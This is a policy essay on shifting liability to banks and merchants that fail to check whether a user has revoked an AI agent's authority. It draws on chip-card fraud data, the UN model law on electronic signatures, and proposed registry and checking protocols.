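Under US law, Maya probably loses the $250 in transfer B because she had told her provider, but not her bank, about the revocation when the money left. A liability shift could change that by moving the loss to a party that failed to do something, in this case check whether an agent still had authority. If pressing "disconnect" had put Maya's revocation on a record that her bank had to consult, the bank would have had to refuse the transfer or cover the loss.

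Counterparties currently have little reason to check whether an agent's authority has been revoked. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers a registry of AI agents, cites a 2011 federal court decision for the general rule that outsiders needn't ask how far an agent's authority extends unless something looks wrong. Checking can even leave a counterparty worse off, because apparent authority can outlast a revocation. A shop that checks and finds a revocation can no longer claim that it relied on the agent's authority, though it often could have if it had never checked. *How to Count AIs* expects many businesses to take part in a registry voluntarily, but not enough, because some agents will lie about their identity and some counterparties prefer not to ask, since they "cannot be blamed for what they did not know."

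### The terms of a workable rule

Whoever writes the rule, whether a legislature or a card network, has to settle six points. The table gives one possible version, and its time limits are only examples.

| Term | Possible version |
|---|---|
| Official channel | The principal revokes through her bank, her wallet or a public registry, which gives her a dated receipt |
| Moment of effect | When the channel records the revocation, even if nobody has read it |
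| Who must check | Any bank or merchant that deals with an agent, for payments above a set amount and for all irreversible ones |
| Safe harbour | A counterparty doesn't bear the loss if it checked within the previous 5 minutes and the reply was "active" |
| Grace period | For 10 minutes after a revocation, a counterparty doesn't bear the loss even if it didn't check |
| Proof | The principal produces her receipt, and the counterparty produces the signed, dated reply to its check |

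The official channel should add to the ordinary rules on notice, not replace them. A shop that has read a customer's e-mail revoking her agent's authority shouldn't be able to keep her money just because she didn't also use the registry.

The counterparty should check for a revocation just before it commits itself. For an instant bank transfer, that is just before the money leaves. For a shop that accepts orders only by shipping them, it is just before dispatch, so checking the day before, when the order arrived, would be too early.

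Suppose the channel records a revocation at 12:00. A shop that accepts the agent's order at 12:06 without checking is within the grace period, so the principal still bears the loss. If the shop accepts at 12:20 without checking, it bears the loss. If it accepts at 12:20 after receiving an "active" reply at 12:18, the safe harbour protects it, and the loss should go to the channel's operator, whose record was out of date.

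The length of the grace period is hard to choose because counterparties' systems need time to pick up a revocation, but an agent that spends $40 a minute can spend $400 in 10 minutes. Utah's old act on digital signatures gave its database a business day, which would be far too long here, while European payment law gives a bank no time once a customer has notified it. One compromise would be to cover losses during the grace period with a small fee on each check, since the principal has by then done everything she can.

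Transfer B left 30 minutes after Maya disconnected the assistant, so her bank would have borne the loss under a 10-minute grace period, and Maya would have borne it under a one-hour one. In either case, the bank would have needed to connect her revocation with the payment, but the assistant was signing in as her. The rule would therefore have to let a revocation name a shared login, which the bank would suspend until she set a new password.

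If a merchant can't produce a reply to its revocation check, the rule should treat the merchant as not having checked. Otherwise a merchant could defend itself more easily by keeping poor records.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The main argument for a liability shift is that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost, an idea usually credited to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. That party will pay for prevention as long as it costs less than the expected loss; otherwise it will accept the occasional loss. Zhang and Xu apply a similar principle to AI agents and would assign responsibility for a risk to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. They acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce one particular liability rule, so the principle rests on the general argument.

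Before a revocation, the principal can usually prevent a loss more easily than anyone else, because she chooses the agent and can cap its spending. Afterward, she has few good options. If her agent had dealt with 40 shops and contacting each took three minutes, she would need two hours to notify them all, assuming she could remember them. A shop's computer could check the agent's status in less than a second.

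The agent's provider could often prevent the loss even more cheaply by not sending the order, which supports Zhang and Xu's view that the provider should be primarily responsible. Both companies can share the responsibility if the counterparty refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the provider. The customer gets her money quickly from a company she can find, and the provider still has a reason to fix its software. The counterparty would bear the risk that the provider couldn't pay, which is a good reason for high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond, as Zhang and Xu suggest.

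Merchants would pass on some of the cost in higher prices, so customers who never use agents might pay a little toward protecting those who do. Charging a fee only on agent orders would avoid this, but would make agents less attractive to honest users.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple model shows which orders a counterparty would check if it had to bear the loss. Let p be the probability that the principal has already revoked the agent's authority, L the loss if the counterparty goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when:

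**p × L > c**

Suppose that a check costs $0.02 and that one agent order in 20,000 comes after a revocation. Checking 20,000 orders would cost $400 and catch one bad order, so checking saves money only if that order would have cost the merchant more than $400. The merchant would therefore skip the check on a $180 order, where the expected loss is 0.9 cents, but run it on a $5,000 order, where the expected loss is 25 cents.

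If the merchant doesn't bear the loss, its L is zero and it has no financial reason to check even the $5,000 order. Shifting liability to the merchant gives it a reason to check that order. For the $180 order, the shift changes only who pays, because the merchant still doesn't check but now refunds the occasional customer whose agent bought something after she had revoked its authority. That outcome is reasonable, since spending $400 on checks to prevent a $180 loss would be wasteful.

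The result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are again illustrative:

| Change from the starting figures | Checking pays above | $180 order | $5,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | Not checked | Checked |
| A check costs half a cent | $100 | Checked | Checked |
| The merchant also pays a $250 penalty for each revoked order it accepts | $150 | Checked | Checked |
| One check in 10,000 wrongly blocks a sale that would have earned $50 | $500 | Not checked | Checked |
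| A check catches only half of revocations, and there is no safe harbour | $800 | Not checked | Checked |

Penalties and cheaper checks both lead merchants to check the $180 order, but only cheaper checks reduce the total cost. With the penalty, merchants would spend $400 on checks for every $180 they saved. A penalty would make sense if these orders often caused harm that a refund doesn't cover, such as a missed rent payment.

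The last row shows why a safe harbour matters. A merchant that uses an imperfect check would otherwise still pay for the revocations it misses, so checking would be worth less to it. Under a safe harbour, checking removes the merchant's whole exposure and the threshold returns to $400. However, merchants would then look for the cheapest check that qualifies, even if it caught very little, so the rule has to specify how recent and reliable a check must be.

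The 2-cent figure may be too high. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, the larger US debit card issuers spent an average of 4.1 cents to authorize, clear and settle a transaction, not counting fraud losses. A separate 2-cent check would raise that cost by about half. If the issuer included the agent's status in the approval message it already sends, the extra cost would probably be much lower.

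The loss may also be smaller than the price. A shop that gets an unused $180 lamp back might lose only $20 in shipping and handling, which would make checking even less worthwhile. A bank that sends $180 to a stranger may lose all of it, which supports stricter checks for transfers than for returnable goods.

A threshold for each order would also give agents, or whoever controls them, a reason to split purchases. Twenty-eight orders of $180 total $5,040, but none reaches $400. The rule should therefore count everything the agent has spent with that counterparty since the last check.

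### What the chip-card shift did

The United States has tried a large-scale liability shift to deal with counterfeit cards. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so a chip card is much harder to copy than one with only a magnetic stripe. But banks gained little from issuing chip cards that shops couldn't read, and shops gained little from buying chip terminals if few customers had the cards.

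In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that, from October 1, 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would bear the fraud loss when the customer's bank had issued a chip card. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank would still pay, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Cooper and Zywicki point out in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that the change came from private action, not a government mandate. Card networks could introduce a similar rule for AI agents without waiting for Congress, though it wouldn't cover bank transfers such as A, B and C.

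Merchants responded quickly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. The effect on fraud was much less even, as the Kansas City Fed's debit card figures show:

| Measure | 2015 | 2021 or 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person debit payments made with a chip | Under 5% | Nearly 90% (2022) |
| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 spent in person, on Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $9.10 (2021) |
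| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 spent in person, on networks that traditionally use PINs | $3.20 | $1.70 (2021) |
| Lost-or-stolen card fraud per $10,000 spent in person, on Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $1.60 | $4.50 (2021) |

Visa's own figures are more favorable. Its losses from counterfeit cards in early 2019 were 62% lower across all merchants than in the summer of 2015, and 87% lower at merchants that had completed the upgrade. Criminals had good reason to move from upgraded shops to others, so the 62% is the better measure of the overall effect. Visa counted dollars lost on its own credit and debit cards, whereas the Kansas City Fed measured debit fraud as a share of spending and followed it for two more years. In the Fed's figures, the rate on the large networks fell to $6.60 by 2017 before climbing back.

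One likely reason for the rebound is that chip cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copied stripe data onto new cards with deliberately damaged chips, and when a terminal couldn't read the chip, it could fall back to the stripe. The card's issuer is generally liable for counterfeit fraud in a fallback payment, so a merchant with a chip terminal has little financial reason to refuse one. A rule for AI agents could fail in the same way. If a merchant rejects a revoked token but then accepts a card number typed in by the same agent, the agent can still make the purchase. The merchant should therefore be liable for any order it could tell came from the revoked agent, whichever credential the agent used.

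Some fraud may also have moved online. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. But people were also buying more online, and Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, measured remote debit fraud as a share of remote spending. On the large networks, that rate rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the shift could have had much effect. It rose by less than $2 over the next two years. Many other countries saw a sharp increase in remote fraud after they adopted chips, so the risk is real even if the US figures show little sign of it.

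Merchants' share of all debit card fraud losses reported by the larger issuers rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, while the issuers' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, according to the Federal Reserve. The growth of online shopping explains part of the change, because these figures include online fraud, for which merchants were usually liable anyway. More worryingly, cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%, although the liability shift hadn't changed their legal protection. Hayashi suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or cardholders slower to report fraud, but says the cause is unknown. A rule meant to move losses from principals to counterparties should say so expressly, and regulators should check who actually pays.

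Online card payments offer an example of a safe harbour. 3D Secure lets a merchant ask the card's issuer to verify the customer, for instance with a one-time code. If a verified payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer generally bears the loss instead of the merchant. Yet US merchants have adopted the system much less widely than those in Europe and Australia. The extra step can annoy customers and lose sales, so protection from fraud losses wasn't enough to persuade many merchants. Checking an agent's status wouldn't interrupt the customer, so a safe harbour should be more effective there.

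The chip-card figures don't isolate the effect of liability. Banks were sending out chip cards at the same time, and large data breaches at retailers such as Target and Home Depot had increased the pressure to act. Still, merchants had to buy new terminals, and their rapid switch would be hard to explain without the threat of fraud losses.

### A model law that already requires checking

The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002) already contains the core of a rule for shifting liability to the counterparty. Under Article 11, anyone who relies on an electronic signature bears the legal consequences of failing to take reasonable steps to verify it. If a certificate supports the signature, those steps include checking whether the certificate has been suspended or revoked. Several countries have since enacted the rule.

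The model law also gives duties to signers and certifiers. A signer who knows that someone else may have her key must promptly warn those likely to rely on it. A certifier must let them find out whether the key is still valid and whether the certifier offers a timely revocation service. If it does, it must keep the service available.

This would suit a company whose agent signs orders with its own certificate, but it fits Maya's case less well. The signer's duty to warn arises when someone may have compromised the key, while a principal may dismiss an agent because she no longer wants it. The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves courts to decide which orders need a check and how recent it must be. The parties can also change these rules by contract, so a large shop might use its terms to escape the duty to check. Consumer protection law, which the model law does not override, would limit that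 tactic in some countries.

### AULA: sending the revocation to every counterparty

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which relies mainly on contracts. Each agent is listed in a registry that links it to a responsible person or company. Businesses that expect their agents to deal with one another sign a contract in advance, and each runs a checkpoint that tests every order against the contract.

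Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent orders flour from a mill under such a contract, using a credential that expires at 12:30. The bakery revokes the agent's authority at 12:00:

1. The system that holds the agent's legal status marks the authority as ended and sends the revocation to the mill's checkpoint.
2. If the agent orders at 12:05, the checkpoint refuses the order and records the refusal.
3. If the message doesn't reach the mill, the checkpoint may go on accepting orders until 12:30, when the credential expires.
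4. The record shows when the bakery revoked the authority and when the mill received the message. The contract says who bears the loss from any order the mill accepted in between.

The contract can also provide that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. If the mill had agreed to verify the agent's authority but went ahead with a credential that failed the check, it would struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on that credential. The companies could even agree on the damages in advance.

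This would settle many disputes between regular trading partners, but it would do much less for a consumer whose agent buys from shops she has never heard of. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that whether a registry entry counts as notice to people outside the contract depends on legislation. Even between businesses, a clause requiring 30 days' notice could defeat an emergency stop, because the system enforces any notice period in the contract before a revocation takes effect. The contract should exempt a principal from the notice period when she wants to stop her own agent immediately.

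The proposal has no test results yet. A simulation is running on a supercomputer to compare the harm that agents cause with and without AULA, and a separate paper will report the figures. The proposal presents its statements that the system prevents certain failures as design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

### Provable Authority: asking again at every payment

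In a second proposal, the counterparty asks for the agent's status instead of waiting for a message. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority at each "reliance event", meaning each time another party is about to depend on it. An earlier approval isn't enough, even if it came from the same session. The paper comes from executives of ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services.

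The counterparty may use a saved status only if it is recent:

**age of the saved status ≤ the smaller of the limit for that level of risk and the limit in the applicable policy**

If a low-risk payment allows a status up to 60 minutes old but a company's policy allows only 15, the 15-minute limit applies. A status issued at 12:00 is then good until 12:15. Blackburn and colleagues suggest three levels of checking:

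| Risk | Typical payment | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small and reversible, to a known payee | A saved status, within the longest time limit |
| Standard | A normal supplier's bill within the usual limits | A more recent saved status, or a live check if something has changed |
| High | Large, irreversible, or to a new payee or account | A live check, and often a person's approval |

If all the checks succeed, the system sets the money aside, then issues a credential that covers only that payment and expires within seconds or minutes. In the paper's example, a company's agent has $5,000 left in its monthly budget and submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. The system reserves $4,000 for one and refuses the other, because only $1,000 is left.

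The three levels resemble the checking model's result in that the most thorough checks go to payments with the highest expected loss. The protocol also records the facts a merchant would need to claim a safe harbour: which status the counterparty relied on, when it did so, and how old that status was allowed to be.

But Blackburn and colleagues say that their protocol's records don't guarantee how liability will be assigned, and they list the use of a slightly outdated status among the remaining risks. They report no tests. Existing bank and card systems don't generally accept the protocol's credentials, so each would need its own connection.

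When a revocation message gets lost, the counterparty sees nothing unusual and goes on accepting orders, as the gateways did in Liu and colleagues' tests. With a live check, the counterparty at least knows when it has no answer. A liability rule should therefore require a live check for large payments, even where the system also sends revocation messages.

### False and malicious revocations

An official channel for revocations would give abusive partners and others a new way to sabotage someone's agent. A business rival, for instance, might file a false revocation for a company's purchasing agent on the day of a product launch. A duty to check for revocations would make the attack more effective, because every counterparty would act on the false record.

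The limits suggested earlier for emergency freezes would reduce the damage, and a permanent revocation should require much stronger proof of identity. Anyone who knowingly files a false revocation should have to pay for the harm. Zhang and Xu would hold a platform responsible if it refuses an agent without giving logged reasons. To protect counterparties, a freeze in the official record should count as a good reason, even if it later turns out to be malicious. Otherwise a merchant could have to pay whether it accepted the order or refused it.

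### Buyers who revoke to escape a purchase

Suppose an agent buys a nonrefundable plane ticket for $600 at 14:00, and by 14:05 the price has dropped to $450. The customer might then revoke the agent's authority and claim she never wanted the ticket. This shouldn't work, because a revocation affects only later commitments. The channel sets the time of the revocation, so she can't backdate it, and the airline has a confirmation from 14:00.

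She could try a cleverer scheme by revoking the agent's authority before the purchase but leaving the agent running. She would then keep the ticket if its price rose and disown it if the price fell. An airline that checked for revocation would refuse the order, so the scheme would work only against sellers that didn't check, including those whose items are too cheap to make checking worthwhile. The rule should deny a refund to a principal who deliberately kept the agent running, and ordinary contract law already makes it hard to disown something she has used. Sellers could also watch for customers who repeatedly make such claims.

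### A registry that sees every purchase

If merchants had to ask a central registry about each order, the registry could learn where people shop and how often. That information would be valuable to advertisers, and dangerous if it revealed visits to a clinic or a lawyer.

Most checks don't need to reveal to the registry where an agent is shopping. Published status lists like those described earlier avoid this, and AULA lets a counterparty use saved registry records. The agent could also collect a signed statement from the registry every few minutes that its authority is still active, and show it to the merchant. Those requests would reveal that the agent was running but not where it was shopping. Websites can already prove the status of their security certificates in a similar way.

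Live checks for large payments would still reveal something, so the law should limit how long a registry may keep its records and what it may do with them. Privacy protections can also make suspicious activity harder to detect. AULA has an encrypted mode that hides the content of transactions from the system that compares the parties' records, so that system can't spot patterns that appear only in the content.

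### Small and offline merchants

A small shop can't build its own system for checking agents, and a market stall may have no reliable internet connection. The shift to chip cards raised the same concern, and adoption took time. A year after the shift began, 36% of US storefronts accepted chip cards, according to Visa (2016), and by mid-2019 the figure was 80%. More than three-quarters of the early adopters' locations were small or medium-sized businesses, so many small firms could manage the change. But because most shops are small, that share doesn't show that small firms found it as easy as large ones did.

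Payment companies could do most of the checking. If a shop's card processor also checked whether an agent's authority had been revoked, the shop wouldn't need new equipment, and the processor could take on the liability for a fee. Applying the rule only above a minimum amount would exempt most everyday purchases. An offline seller could accept small orders on a credential that expires quickly and hold larger ones until it reconnected.

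Lawmakers could also phase in the duty, starting with banks and large online shops. The card networks gave gas stations until October 2020, five years longer than other merchants. But during such a delay, fraudsters can concentrate on whoever is still exempt.

### Outages

When the revocation channel fails, counterparties can't tell which agents still have authority. If they refused every order, one technical fault could stop agent purchases across the country. If they accepted every order, an attacker could disable the channel and then spend freely with a revoked agent.

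Blackburn and colleagues would have counterparties hold, review or refuse a payment, depending on its risk, when they can't get the agent's current status. Suppose the status channel goes down at 10:00 and the rule lets merchants use a saved status for one hour on orders under $100. A shop could accept a $60 order at 10:40 but would have to hold a $900 one. After 11:00 it would have to hold orders of either size or accept them at its own risk.

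If a shop keeps to those limits and the order still turns out to have come from a revoked agent, the channel's operator should cover the loss, because it is best placed to keep the service running. Similarly, under the UN model law, a certifier that offers a revocation service but fails to keep it available must bear the legal consequences.
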